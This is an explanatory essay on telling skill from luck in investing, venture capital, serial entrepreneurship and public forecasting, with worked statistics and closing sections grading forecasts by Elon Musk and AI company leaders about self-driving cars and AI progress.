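The factors account for nearly all of the gain on Berkshire's listed shares. Buffett bought cheap, safe shares in profitable and stable companies, and such shares did well whoever owned them. For Berkshire as a whole, the factors leave an alpha of 5.4% a year unexplained. That estimate is well above zero but too uncertain to rule out luck, since the data are consistent with anything from slightly below zero to about 12% a year. At the same rate, it would take 67 years of data to reach a t-statistic of 2.

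### Does explaining the returns remove the skill?

Frazzini and colleagues conclude that Buffett's success is "neither luck nor magic" but a reward for owning these types of shares with borrowed money. They insist that this does not diminish his achievement. He chose his principles half a century before they wrote, and academics published the factors for safety and quality only in the 2010s. He also kept to his method between June 1998 and February 2000, when Berkshire lost 44% of its market value while the market gained 32%. Many fund managers would have lost their clients or their jobs after such a result.

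A sceptic could reply that the choice of shares looks wise partly because of hindsight. Researchers who already know which shares did well can find a factor that describes them, and a person who happened to prefer that type of share in 1965 will then look wise. This worry has less force for cheapness, since Benjamin Graham and David Dodd had already given reasons in 1934 for buying cheap shares. Buffett had learned their argument and acted on it before the results were known.

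So the factors describe Buffett's skill more than they explain it away, but they change what sort of skill it seems to be. If a few rules account for most of the result, his forty years of successful share purchases are closer to evidence of a few correct judgements, made early and followed with unusual patience, than of hundreds of separate correct judgements about companies. This explanation also adds to the doubt about how independent the records from Graham-and-Doddsville are.

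A rule that copies Buffett's style is harder to follow than it sounds. Frazzini and colleagues built a simulated portfolio with his tilts towards cheap, safe and high-quality shares, and it earned more than Berkshire. But it held about $5 of assets for each dollar of its own capital, bet against other shares and paid no trading costs. A simpler version, which held the 50 shares that best fitted his style and borrowed nothing, earned 8.4% a year above the safe rate, against 7.5% for the market. It took less risk than the market, but its return was too close to the market's to make an investor famous. The researchers also work at AQR, an investment firm that may use similar methods, so they have some interest in the idea that a systematic rule can match a great stock picker.

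Frazzini and colleagues asked whether Buffett was better at choosing companies or at running them. The listed shares Berkshire held did better for their risk than the companies it owned outright, which suggests that his skill lay mostly in choosing. This conclusion is tentative, because they had to infer the private companies' returns from Berkshire's own share price. If it is right, then even within business his record gives more support to his views on which companies to buy than to his views on how to manage them.

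The regression also gives a single alpha for the whole period, although Buffett's lead over the market shrank. From 1981 to 1985, Berkshire returned 28.6% a year above the safe rate while the market returned 4.8%. From 2011 to 2015, Berkshire returned 10.8% and the market 12.1%. One likely reason is that Berkshire had grown too large to put much of its money into small bargains.

Alpha can be a misleading measure of a manager's skill because it doesn't account for the size of the fund. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen argue that typical fund managers are skilled but that their clients get little benefit. Investors add money to a successful fund until the manager runs out of good ideas for it. A manager who beats the market by 3% on $100 million adds $3 million a year, while one who beats it by 0.5% on $1 billion adds $5 million,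 despite a much lower alpha.

Fame might also add to an investor's record. *The Buffett Effect* (2026) finds an immediate premium in share prices when well-known managers disclose their purchases, even after controlling for the managers' past stock-picking. By day 30, the premium is no longer statistically significant under six of the eight measures of skill used. An effect that weak after a month can't account for much of a forty-year record.

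### Rich households in Sweden and Norway

Most wealthy people don't publish monthly returns, but Scandinavian tax records show what whole populations own. In *Rich Pickings*, Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2020) used the balance sheets of every Swedish household from 2000 to 2007 to estimate the return each household could expect from its exposure to known risks. This expected return was 8.3 percentage points a year above the safe rate for the richest 0.01%, and 4.5 to 5 points above it for households across the middle of the wealth distribution.

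The rich earned more because they took more risk. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quotes figures from an earlier version of the study by Bach and colleagues, in which risky assets made up 21% of the median household's holdings and 95% of those of the top 0.01%. After allowing for risk, the researchers found no sign that the rich were better at picking shares or private companies. They also found that larger American charitable foundations earned more over 28 years, and that exposure to the share market explained the difference.

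The richest households also held concentrated bets. The part of their returns unrelated to the wider market had a volatility of 27.5% a year, against 6% for households between the 80th and 90th percentiles of wealth. Such bets produce a few enormous winners, like the lucky people in the one-share example. Borrowing also plays a part. The richest households owed little themselves, but they invested in private firms that had borrowed heavily, according to the paper's summary on VoxEU.

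Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, reached a more favourable view of the wealthy using Norwegian tax records from 2004 to 2015. Wealth, mix of assets, exposure to the market and similar characteristics explained about a third of the variation in returns. Adding a constant for each person, to capture whatever made that person do better or worse year after year, raised the share to about half. These constants had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points a year.

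The Norwegian study's most persuasive evidence comes from bank deposits. The state insured them, so depositors took no risk, but some people still consistently earned higher interest than others. This lasting difference may only show that some people bother to move their savings to a better bank, which is sensible but doesn't require a talent for judging companies.

The two groups disagree most about private firms, which made up 85% of the assets of the richest 0.01% in Norway. A private firm has no share price, so both groups had to estimate its return. Fagereng and colleagues divided its profits by the value its owners reported for tax. If a firm is worth $100 million and earns $8 million, its return is 8%, but an owner who reports a value of $50 million will seem to earn 16%. He is likely to understate the value again the next year, so his high return would look like lasting talent. Fagereng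 and colleagues recognise this problem and try other ways of valuing the firms.

Bach and colleagues valued private firms by comparing them with similar listed ones. This avoids the tax problem, but it makes a private firm's value follow the share market, which may make its returns look more like a reward for market risk than they are. Norwegian households also held less in listed shares and funds than Swedish households did (7.6% of national income, compared with 34.3%), so market risk could explain less of their returns.

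Both main findings could be right. The rich as a group may earn no more than would be expected for the risks they take, while some individuals, rich or not, reliably do better than others. In that case, a fortune on its own mostly shows that someone took risks that paid off. To tell whether that person is a skilled investor, a listener would need to know what they owned and how much they borrowed.

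### When investors mistake risk for skill

Few people make these adjustments, even when they have the figures. Heuer, Merkle and Weber (2017), in *Fooled by Randomness*, presented groups of funds to experienced private investors and asked them to judge which managers had skill. The investors looked at each fund in isolation, without considering how many funds there were and how many would do well by chance. They also gave too little weight to volatility, and so mistook risk-taking for skill.

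The same return can be much weaker evidence of skill when a fund is more volatile. Suppose a skilled manager has an alpha of 3% and an unskilled one has none. Two funds each beat the market by 10 points in a year, after allowing for beta. If the first fund's residual volatility is 5%, its result is 2.8 times as probable for a skilled manager as for an unskilled one. If the second fund's is 20%, the ratio is only 1.07, so its result is almost no evidence of skill.

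Hedge Fund Alpha's *Fooled by Randomness*, a summary of the experiment, reports that the investors noticed which funds were riskier but didn't connect this with skill. About half said they could not, or could hardly, identify skilled managers. But the gamblers are at the top of the rankings, and people who chase past returns still choose from there.

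## Do venture capitalists and founders show repeatable skill?

Venture capitalists buy stakes in young private companies, mostly with other people's money. Their records are harder to judge than those of ordinary fund managers because a venture fund has no daily price, often takes ten years or more to pay out, and may get nearly all its profit from one or two companies.

### What one great investment shows

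Outcomes are *heavy-tailed* when a few extreme successes account for most of the total. Suppose one startup in a hundred returns 100 times the money invested, while the rest return half of it on average. A fund puts $1 million into each of 20 startups. Its $20 million becomes about $110 million if one of them is a big winner and $10 million if none is, so the fund's reputation depends on one choice out of 20.

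About 18% of managers who chose at random would have at least one big winner. A manager who is twice as likely to find one with each investment has a huge talent, which would triple the average profit. Yet only 33% of such managers would have a big winner, 1.8 times the share among random pickers. If one manager in ten has this talent, a manager who backed a big winner has about a 17% chance of having it.

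### Drawing the portfolios again at random

*Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026), by Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, compares real venture portfolios with random ones, a more elaborate version of the coin-flip calculation. It uses data from Crunchbase, a database of publicly announced funding rounds, and covers 26,522 startups and 8,249 investors. The startup figure is the total from three funding stages, so a company that raised money at several stages can be counted more than once.

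The researchers couldn't get the companies' valuations from Crunchbase, so they measured growth by the money each company raised. If a startup raised $4 million in one round and $12 million in the next, its multiple is 3. If it raised nothing more within three years, its multiple is 0. An investor's score is the average multiple of the companies in their portfolio.

Knicker and colleagues then replaced every deal in each portfolio with a random one from the same year, industry and region. An investor who made three European health deals in 2016 would get three random European health deals from 2016. They recalculated the scores and repeated the process 1,000 times. If some investors were much better than others at choosing companies, the real portfolios should have more very high scores than the random ones.

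Scores of 5 or more were about as common in the random portfolios as in the real ones. The real portfolios were slightly less likely to fail completely, meaning that no company raised another round.

The best investors need a separate test, because the best of several thousand random portfolios will also look brilliant. Knicker and colleagues therefore worked out what luck alone would give the investor in each place in the ranking. For the investor in place k out of N, the probability of a score M is proportional to

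S(M)^(k−1) × ρ(M) × F(M)^(N−k)

Here ρ(M) is how common the score M is among random portfolios, S(M) is the share of random portfolios that score higher, and F(M) is the share that score no higher. The formula combines the chances that k − 1 investors do better than M, that one investor gets M, and that everyone else does no better. For the top investor, k is 1 and the first term drops out.

The top investors tended to score a little lower than luck alone would produce at their rank. Across the whole ranking, most scores were within two standard deviations of the score expected from luck. So even the best result is no better than you would expect from the luckiest of thousands of random pickers.

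This comparison can only reveal differences in skill between investors, so it doesn't show that venture capitalists have no skill. The random portfolios contained only companies that some venture capitalist had chosen. If every investor were equally good at turning away hopeless startups, the real and random portfolios would still match.

The measure of growth is also rough, because it compares the amounts a company raises rather than its value. If a company sells a fifth of its shares for $4 million and later another fifth for $12 million, its value has tripled. If it has to sell two-fifths to get the $12 million, its value has grown by only half, but the multiple is 3 in both cases. A company that becomes profitable and never needs more money gets a 0. The data also stop at the Series C funding round, which often comes years before investors can sell their shares and learn what they earned.

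The top investors in this ranking are probably not the famous ones either. Knicker and colleagues included anyone with at least two investments, and an average of two multiples varies far more than an average of fifty. So many of the top places must belong to investors with a tiny portfolio and one very high return.

The random draw also assumes that any investor could have joined any deal of the right type, but popular startups can choose their investors. Each investor has one score for the whole period, so the test doesn't show whether the same people did well twice.

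### Do the same firms win again?

A venture firm raises a new fund every few years, so we can check whether its success repeats. *Has persistence persisted in private equity?* (Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,408 American venture funds that started between 1984 and 2015. Its figures come from the accounts of the funds' clients, so a firm could not hide a bad fund by declining to report it.

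Harris and colleagues scored each fund by comparing what its clients received after fees with what the same money would have earned in the S&P 500. A score of 1 means the fund matched the index. They sorted the funds from each starting year into quarters by score. For 765 funds, they also knew how the same firm's previous fund had done. The table shows how often the new fund reached the top quarter.

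| Rank of the firm's previous fund | Using its final result | Using its result when the firm raised the new fund |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 45.1% | 33.5% |
| Second quarter | 25.5% | 28.3% |
| Third quarter | 16.6% | 19.2% |
| Bottom quarter | 10.4% | 18.3% |

The 45.1% is 107 funds out of 237. If the previous fund made no difference, the figure would be about 27%. This is slightly more than a quarter because the 765 funds did better than the others in the sample. Firms whose previous fund finished in the top quarter then averaged a score of 2.22, compared with 0.75 for firms whose previous fund finished in the bottom quarter.

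But clients have to decide whether to join a firm's new fund before they know how the old one will finish. Firms usually ask for more money three to five years into a fund's life, or sooner, when much of its value is still an estimate. If the repeat rate is calculated only from what clients could have known at that point, it falls to 33.5%, and to 30.4% for funds that started after 2000.

In those later years, funds that followed a successful one did no better than first-time funds. Funds whose predecessor looked like a top-quarter fund scored 1.37 on average, while first-time funds scored 1.45. The gap is small enough to be chance, and Harris and colleagues point out that experienced people who have left established firms may run many of the first-time funds.

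Two funds from one firm sometimes own shares in the same company, so a single lucky investment could lift both and look like persistence. To reduce this problem, Harris and colleagues also compared each fund with the one the firm raised two funds earlier. Among venture funds, the earlier fund's performance still predicted the later one's, though less strongly. With the same comparison, they found no persistence in buyout funds, which buy established companies. One of the four researchers worked for a private equity firm and another had advised several, but neither would have had much to gain from the finding about buyout funds.

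### Real differences hidden by luck

Korteweg and Sørensen (2017), in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, estimated how large the lasting differences between firms are. They treated a fund's return over ten years as the sum of three parts. One is a constant that belongs to the firm and affects all its funds. Another comes from events in a particular year, which affect every fund the firm is running at the time. The remainder is luck that affects only one fund. For venture funds, the variance of returns, a measure of how widely they spread, breaks down as follows:

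6.933 (total) = 0.243 (lasting differences) + 0.675 (shared years) + 6.015 (luck of the single fund)

Lasting differences between firms make up only 3.5% of the total variation in returns, because luck accounts for so much of it. These differences are still worth a lot of money. If firms were ranked by lasting performance, one a quarter of the way down the list would earn its clients 6.6 percentage points more a year than one three-quarters of the way down.

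This also means clients can learn very little from one fund. If a new firm's first fund beats expectations by 10 points a year, its clients should raise their estimate of the firm by only about a third of a point (3.5% of the 10). Korteweg and Sørensen calculate that a venture firm with a top-quarter record over five funds has a 37% chance of really being among the best quarter of firms, compared with 25% for a firm chosen at random. Even after 50 funds, the chance would be only 53%. No firm in their data had run anywhere near 50 funds, and about 95% had run five or fewer.

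These numbers suggest how the random-portfolio result and the persistence of venture funds can both hold. If lasting differences account for 3.5% of the variance, removing them would narrow the spread of results by less than 2%. Knicker and colleagues would have found a difference that small very hard to detect, especially with a rough measure of growth. Checking whether the same firms succeed again is a better way to find it. The random portfolios mostly test whether results as a whole look different from luck, while studies of persistence test whether a firm's past helps to predict its future.

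Estimates differ on how well a venture firm's past returns predict its future ones. If returns followed a bell curve, Korteweg and Sørensen's estimates would imply that about 29% of top-quarter funds are followed by another from the same firm, well below the 45% that Harris and colleagues found. One possible reason is that a few enormous returns greatly increase the variance but hardly change the rankings. The studies also use different databases and measures of return. It seems safe to say that some venture firms are persistently better for their clients than others, but how much better is uncertain.

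### How early luck can last

Korteweg and Sørensen use "skill" to mean any lasting difference in what clients earn, whatever causes it. In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018) looked for the cause by following the investments that American venture firms made between 1961 and 2008. They mainly counted an investment as a success if the company later went public.

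About one investment in five succeeded in this sense. For each additional success among a firm's first ten investments, the success rate of all its later investments was about 1.6 percentage points higher. The advantage lasted for years but had largely disappeared by about the sixtieth company a firm invested in.

Roughly half of this advantage came from where and when the firms invested, and that half disappeared when Nanda and colleagues compared only investments from the same year, state, industry and stage of growth. They then looked at how other investors had done in the same places and at the same times as a firm's first ten investments. This predicted the firm's later success about as well as its own early results did. If the early winners had been much better at choosing companies, their own results should have been the better predictor. The argument is not conclusive, because a firm's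 results from only ten investments would be a poor measure of its skill anyway.

Being in the right place at the right time could be a skill too, if some investors can see which industry will boom next. To test this, Nanda and colleagues looked at firms that moved into industries, regions or stages outside their first ten investments. The early winners were no better than the early losers at choosing new industries, regions or stages.

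However, the early winners began to invest differently. They joined more deals with other investors, invested in bigger groups, and became better connected in the industry. They also put less of their money into first funding rounds, when it is hardest to tell which companies will succeed. These changes accounted for 57% to 74% of the advantage that remained among comparable investments.

Nanda and colleagues think that early success gave these firms access to better deals. Anyone can buy shares in a listed company at the market price, but the founder of a promising startup can often choose between investors, and may accept a lower price from a famous one. Other venture capitalists also prefer to share deals with successful firms. Chris Dixon, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that success in venture capital is "10% about picking, and 90% about sourcing the right deals"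 and persuading founders to accept the money.

This could turn luck into a long record. Suppose that neither Anna nor Ben can tell good startups from bad, so both choose at random, and that one in ten of the startups they see will succeed. One of Anna's first companies becomes famous. Better founders now come to her, and one in five of the startups she sees will succeed, while nothing changes for Ben. Over the next 100 investments each, Anna can expect 20 successes and Ben 10. Her results would pass a test of persistence, and chance alone could not explain the difference between them.

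A client should still prefer Anna to Ben, because her access will probably keep making money. Someone who wants an opinion of a startup has much less reason to prefer her. Her record shows that good founders want her money, but her judgement is no better than Ben's, so she would do no better than he does if she had to choose among the companies he sees.

Real venture capitalists are unlikely to be as evenly matched as Anna and Ben. Nanda and colleagues could not see which deals each firm wanted but failed to get, so they inferred access from how firms invested. A firm might become well connected because other investors have noticed that its partners are good. Counting companies that go public also leaves out the size of the gain, which matters a great deal when outcomes are heavy-tailed. An investor whose company returns 100 times the money gets the same credit as one whose company returns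 twice as much as was invested.

### Founders who start again

Founders offer another test, because some of them start more than one company. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, studied 8,753 founders of American companies with venture funding, mostly from 1986 to 2000. They counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007. After allowing for such things as industry, year and the experience of the investors, they estimated these chances of success:

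| Founder's history | Chance that the new company succeeds |
|---|---|
| Succeeded with an earlier company | 30% |
| Failed with an earlier company | 22% |
| First company | 21% |

The published paper gives 22% and 21% for the last two groups. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, a 2010 summary by Lerner, who co-wrote the paper, gives 20% and 18%.

An earlier success helps predict the next one, but 70% of the founders who had succeeded before did not succeed again. Founders whose earlier companies had not succeeded did about as well as first-time founders. This counts against the idea that founders learn much from failure, at least by this measure.

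Gompers and colleagues think part of the skill is timing. Of the computer companies that started in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those that started in 1985. Founders who started their first company in a good industry and year were more likely to choose a good industry and year for their next one.

This seems to contradict what Nanda and colleagues found about investors. Founders may be better at timing, since they commit years of their lives to one idea. But the tests also differ. Nanda and colleagues looked at what happened when investors moved into new areas, while about 61% of the founders Gompers and colleagues studied stayed in the same industry for their second company. Gompers and colleagues allowed for differences in success rates between industries, but a founder who stays in an industry while it is booming could still look good at timing without having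 foreseen the boom.

Reputation can help founders as well as investors. Engineers may be more willing to join someone who has already built a successful company, and customers may worry less that the new one will disappear. Consistent with this, Gompers and colleagues found that first-time founders had a 21% chance of success when backed by an experienced venture firm and 14% when backed by an inexperienced one, while founders who had succeeded before had nearly equal chances, 32.2% and 31.6%. Perhaps the previously successful founders no longer needed a well-known investor to attract good people. But the pattern would look much the same if they were more able and needed less help, so we can't use it to separate skill from reputation.

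Newer data also show an advantage for founders who have succeeded before. *When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) uses anonymous profiles of 4,500 founders, 9% of whom succeeded. In the part of the data used to build a prediction model, 8.5% of founders who had never sold a company or taken one public succeeded, compared with 22.8% of those who had done so once and 60% of those who had done so twice.

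The 60% comes from a group too small to make it remarkable. Only 106 of these founders had any such earlier success, and 26 of them succeeded again. For all the percentages to be right, only about five founders can have had two earlier successes, and three of those succeeded again. The 22.8% is more reliable because it comes from about 100 people, though most of them still failed.

Choosing founders by their earlier successes would also miss most of the winners, because 84% of the founders who succeeded had never had one. Ihlamur's model used 28 facts about each founder's career, education and earlier companies. For founders outside its training data, about a third of its predictions of success were correct, and it missed 82% of those who did succeed. Ihlamur thinks better predictions would need information about the idea, the team and the state of the market.

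Most businesses never receive venture funding. Among their founders, too, those who start several businesses tend to do better. In *The Productivity Advantage of Serial Entrepreneurs*, Shaw and Sørensen (2017) found that Danish founders who opened more than one firm had 67% higher sales and were 39% more productive than those who opened only one. In *The Impact of Firm Performance on Macroeconomic Outcomes*, De Vera, Félix and colleagues (2024) found that people who owned several firms were three times as likely to own a fast-growing one. Neither comparison shows that founders improve with practice, because those whose first firm does badly may lack the money or desire to open another.

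Chen (2013), in *Selection and Serial Entrepreneurs*, tried to separate these explanations using an American survey that followed the same people over many years. Chen concluded that repeat founders do better mainly because more able people start more firms, and less because they learn by doing. "Ability" here can include anything about a person that stays the same, such as a rich family. There is also some evidence for learning: in *Coming of Age*, Shaw and Sørensen report that when young Danish founders opened a second firm, it had nearly twice the sales of their first. But Danish repeat founders also open larger firms, with more money and staff, and a firm with twice the staff would probably sell more even if its founder had learned nothing.

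## How accurate are the public forecasts of investors and founders?

An investor's returns depend on risk, access and reputation as well as judgement. Public forecasts test judgement more directly, because nobody needs borrowed money or good connections to say whether share prices will rise next year. But many forecasts are too vague for anyone to tell whether they came true.

### What makes a forecast scorable

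People can score a forecast properly only if it gives a date, a clear outcome and a probability. In July 2013 Terry Burnham, a professor at Chapman University, predicted that the Dow would fall to 5,000 before it passed 20,000. He gave no date, but the outcome was clear. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues report in *Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?* that the Dow passed 20,000 in January 2017 without having dropped below 14,700 in the meantime.

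Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and also founded an AI company, has said that by 2030 we will "100%" have an AI system that exceeds the intelligence of all humans combined, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The forecast gives a date and a probability, but there is no agreed way to measure the combined intelligence of humanity. The AI company Anthropic described the "powerful AI" it predicted for early 2027 at much greater length, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* finds it unclear whether the description fits the weakest system that would count or a typical one.

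The usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For someone who is 80% sure:

The event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

The event doesn't happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster's overall score is the average across all their forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster with good *calibration*, whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time, averages 0.16 on those forecasts. If they come true only half the time, the average is 0.34, which is worse than always saying 50%.

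The average must also include the uneventful years. People often check forecasts only after a disaster, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) warns that this rewards constant predictions of calamity. Suppose there is a crash in one year out of ten. In the crash year, a pessimist who is certain of a crash every year gets a perfect score of 0, while a careful forecaster who says 10% every year gets a much worse 0.81. Over all ten years, the pessimist averages 0.90 and the careful forecaster 0.09.

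### How often are market commentators right?

CXO Advisory, an American investment research firm, graded 6,582 forecasts of the US share market by 68 experts. According to Mathematical Investor's *A sobering analysis of financial gurus’ market forecasts* (2014), the forecasts covered 2005 to 2012. CXO used only those the experts had published openly and left out any that were too vague or complicated to judge.

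Bailey and colleagues re-scored the 6,627 forecasts they counted in CXO's data. Even with neutral verdicts treated as correct, only 48% of the forecasts were correct. Random guessing would get 50%, and even that is probably too easy a standard. Share prices rise more often than they fall, so someone who predicted a rise every time would usually do better than chance.

CXO had counted every forecast equally, but Bailey and colleagues gave more weight to long-term and specific ones. A forecast for more than nine months ahead has a time weight of 1, compared with 0.25 for one about the next month. This weight is halved if the forecast is vague. A forecaster's accuracy is the total weight of their correct forecasts divided by the total weight of all their forecasts. Someone who makes one correct, specific forecast about next year (weight 1) and three wrong, vague ones about next week (0.125 each)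 therefore gets 73%, compared with 25% if every forecast counted equally.

With these weights, 23 of the 68 forecasters scored above 50%. Bailey and colleagues think that a few did very well but that most were not significantly different from chance. Chance could explain even the leaders' records. John Buckingham came first with 79%, but without the weighting he was right in only 10 of 17 forecasts, and about 31% of coin-flippers would do at least as well. David Nassar, who led CXO's original ranking, was right 30 times out of 44. Among 68 coin-flippers making 44 forecasts each, an average of about 0.8 would do at least that well.

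The list includes two men who made fortunes by managing other people's money. Ken Fisher was right about 66% of the time over some 120 forecasts. Coin flips would almost never do that well, though someone who always predicted a rise might in a rising market. Jeremy Grantham, who is better known for warnings, was right about 44% of the time over 40 forecasts. A listener couldn't have told from their wealth alone which of them to believe about the market.

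Hit rates also depend on how hard the questions are. The State of AI Report, a yearly review that ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, also has a hit rate of 48%. Of its 69 graded forecasts, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. That rate is excellent if a well-informed person would have given such events a one-in-five chance, but poor if most of them were likely anyway.

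Bailey and colleagues cite the columnist Nir Kaissar, who found a correlation of 0.76 between Wall Street strategists' average forecasts and the year-end level of the S&P 500 from 1999 to 2016. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the index doesn't usually move far in a year. Anyone who guessed that it would stay where it was would also get a high correlation. The strategists did worst when a good forecast would have been most useful. Their forecasts were 26.2% too high on average from 2000 to 2002 and 64.3% too high in 2008, and then too low when the market recovered.

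Knicker and colleagues examined about 460,000 profit forecasts that 2,810 analysts made for American companies from 2012 to 2019. The analysts were persistently too optimistic, though less so as the profit announcement approached. To test whether some analysts were better than others, the researchers randomly shuffled the errors among them, swapping only errors for the same company, year and time before the announcement. Accuracy varied about as much among the real analysts as in the shuffled results, and the best real analysts did slightly worse than the best in the shuffle. This suggests that an analyst with an unusually accurate record has mostly been lucky, though, as with the random venture portfolios, it doesn't show that analysts know nothing.

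### People who make one great call

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), the business-school professors Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that correctly predicting a crash or a boom that almost nobody else foresees may be a sign of poor judgement.

Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. As Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to predict extreme events, so they correctly predict more of the ones that happen.

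Suppose there are five extreme events in 100 quarters. A careful forecaster predicts two and gets one right. A reckless forecaster predicts 30 and gets four right. The careful forecaster has made five mistakes (one false alarm and four missed events), and the reckless one has made 27. But if the two types are equally common, reckless forecasters will make four out of five of the correct predictions of extreme events, so such a prediction is evidence against careful judgement.

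Denrell and Fang found this pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists on interest rates and inflation. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the analyst who correctly predicted six unusual events, more than anyone else, was the least accurate overall. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

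Denrell's example of a great call comes from the economist Sung Won Sohn, who predicted high inflation when most others expected it to be low. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He reasoned that if people would pay that much for jeans, they must have money to spend. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds of the survey.

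A writer on Daily Speculations, a trading website, objects that the data from the survey cover only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. The complaint is fair, because interest rates and inflation took only one path in those years, and a longer period might have favoured different people. Two bad rounds are also little evidence against Sohn. The Wall Street Journal later congratulated him and four other economists on their forecasts from January 2024, according to the National Association of Realtors, whose own economist was one of the five. The argument about rare events doesn't depend on this survey, but the strength of the effect among real forecasters remains uncertain.

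An investor can also make money while being wrong most of the time. Suppose he pays $1 million a year for a contract that pays out $20 million in a crash. He loses money for nine years and collects in the tenth. He has made a profit of $10 million, even though his predictions of a crash were wrong nine times out of ten. He may be an excellent investor, but his predictions are a poor guide to whether there will be a crash next year.

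Robert Prechter, a market analyst, is best remembered for telling his subscribers to sell shortly before the crash of October 1987. In CXO's much later data, he ranked last of the 68 forecasters, with five forecasts right out of 24, and was also last after the weighting, with 17%. A coin-flipper would get five or fewer right out of 24 only about once in 300 attempts. However, the 24 forecasts were probably not independent, since an analyst who keeps predicting a fall while the market rises is repeating a single mistake.

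### Do better forecasters have more followers?

If audiences could recognise good forecasters, the best ones would gradually attract the most followers. In *Finfluencers* (2024), Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues tested this on StockTwits, a social network for people who discuss shares. They used 72 million posts by over 29,000 people to measure the alpha that followers would have earned by acting on each person's advice.

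To separate skill from luck, they assumed that each person's true alpha was positive, zero or negative, and that luck added random noise. They then estimated the share of people in each group. About 28% gave advice worth up to 2.6% a month, and 17% had no skill. Following the other 55% would have lost 2.3% a month compared with a similar investment.

The skilled group had fewer followers than the other two and posted less. The people with negative alphas tended to recommend shares that had just gone up. They and the unskilled group were usually too optimistic, and they posted most around the time prices peaked. Kakhbod and colleagues think users could have identified the better advisers from how they posted, but either didn't notice or didn't care.

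Losses of 2.3% a month come to about 24% a year, which is surprisingly large because anyone could have tried to profit by doing the opposite. Trading costs would reduce that profit, and the split into groups depends on the assumptions about luck. The result may not apply to every site. Kakhbod and colleagues cite research on Seeking Alpha, a more selective site for investment articles, which found that 56% of authors predicted returns correctly. Still, the StockTwits results are a good reason not to treat a large following as a sign of accuracy.

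One explanation is that accurate forecasters can be dull to listen to. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Experts are Almost Always Wrong* quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who described the best forecasters in his research as sceptical of grand schemes and "rather diffident about their own forecasting prowess". Television rewards the opposite style. Denrell says that for sports pundits, attracting viewers matters much more than being right about the next game.

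### Elon Musk and self-driving cars

Founders can be repeatedly wrong about products they are building themselves, even though their involvement might be expected to make them better forecasters than market commentators. Musk, who has made an unusually long series of forecasts about one product, said in almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away or would arrive by the end of the year.

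Some of these forecasts were specific. In April 2019, Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis, cars that carry passengers without a driver, on the road the following year. At the end of 2020 it had none. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat to monitor the car.

Most of the series can be scored without settling what counts as full self-driving, because each time Musk said it was still a year away, he accepted that the previous forecast had failed. So by late 2026 about ten of his forecasts had failed, however one judges the one from 2025.

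Musk didn't usually give a probability, but suppose he was 80% sure each time. With ten failures and one success, his Brier score would be 0.59, far worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50% every time. Someone who said 10% every year would have scored 0.08.

Musk made these mistakes even though he knew far more about Tesla's cars than almost anyone in his audience and had already built successful companies in difficult industries. His record is evidence that he can get such things built, but it's a poor reason to trust the dates he gives. Someone deciding whether to invest in a self-driving car company might reasonably care more about whether the founder can build the cars than about when, but someone deciding whether to train as a taxi driver needs to know the date.

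### When the company leaders were nearly right

Forecasts about AI give more reason to trust founders. Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened by October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concludes that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic but came closer than most other groups. He writes that a listener who took "six months" from a company leader to mean six to 18 months would have "done pretty well".

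AI experts expected progress to be slower than it was. The public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events) were furthest off. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had already reached $100 billion by July.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised people even more. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted this. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

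Schmidt was right, and people who ignored him because he was a rich businessman would have made a mistake. But this is the kind of success that Denrell and Fang warn about. To judge Schmidt's skill as a forecaster, one would need to look at his other bold predictions, including any that failed.

A simple count of hits and misses makes company leaders look much worse than Todd's comparison does. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, listed five prominent predictions as settled by September 2026, and only one had come true. The four misses include Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a forecast by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code by then.

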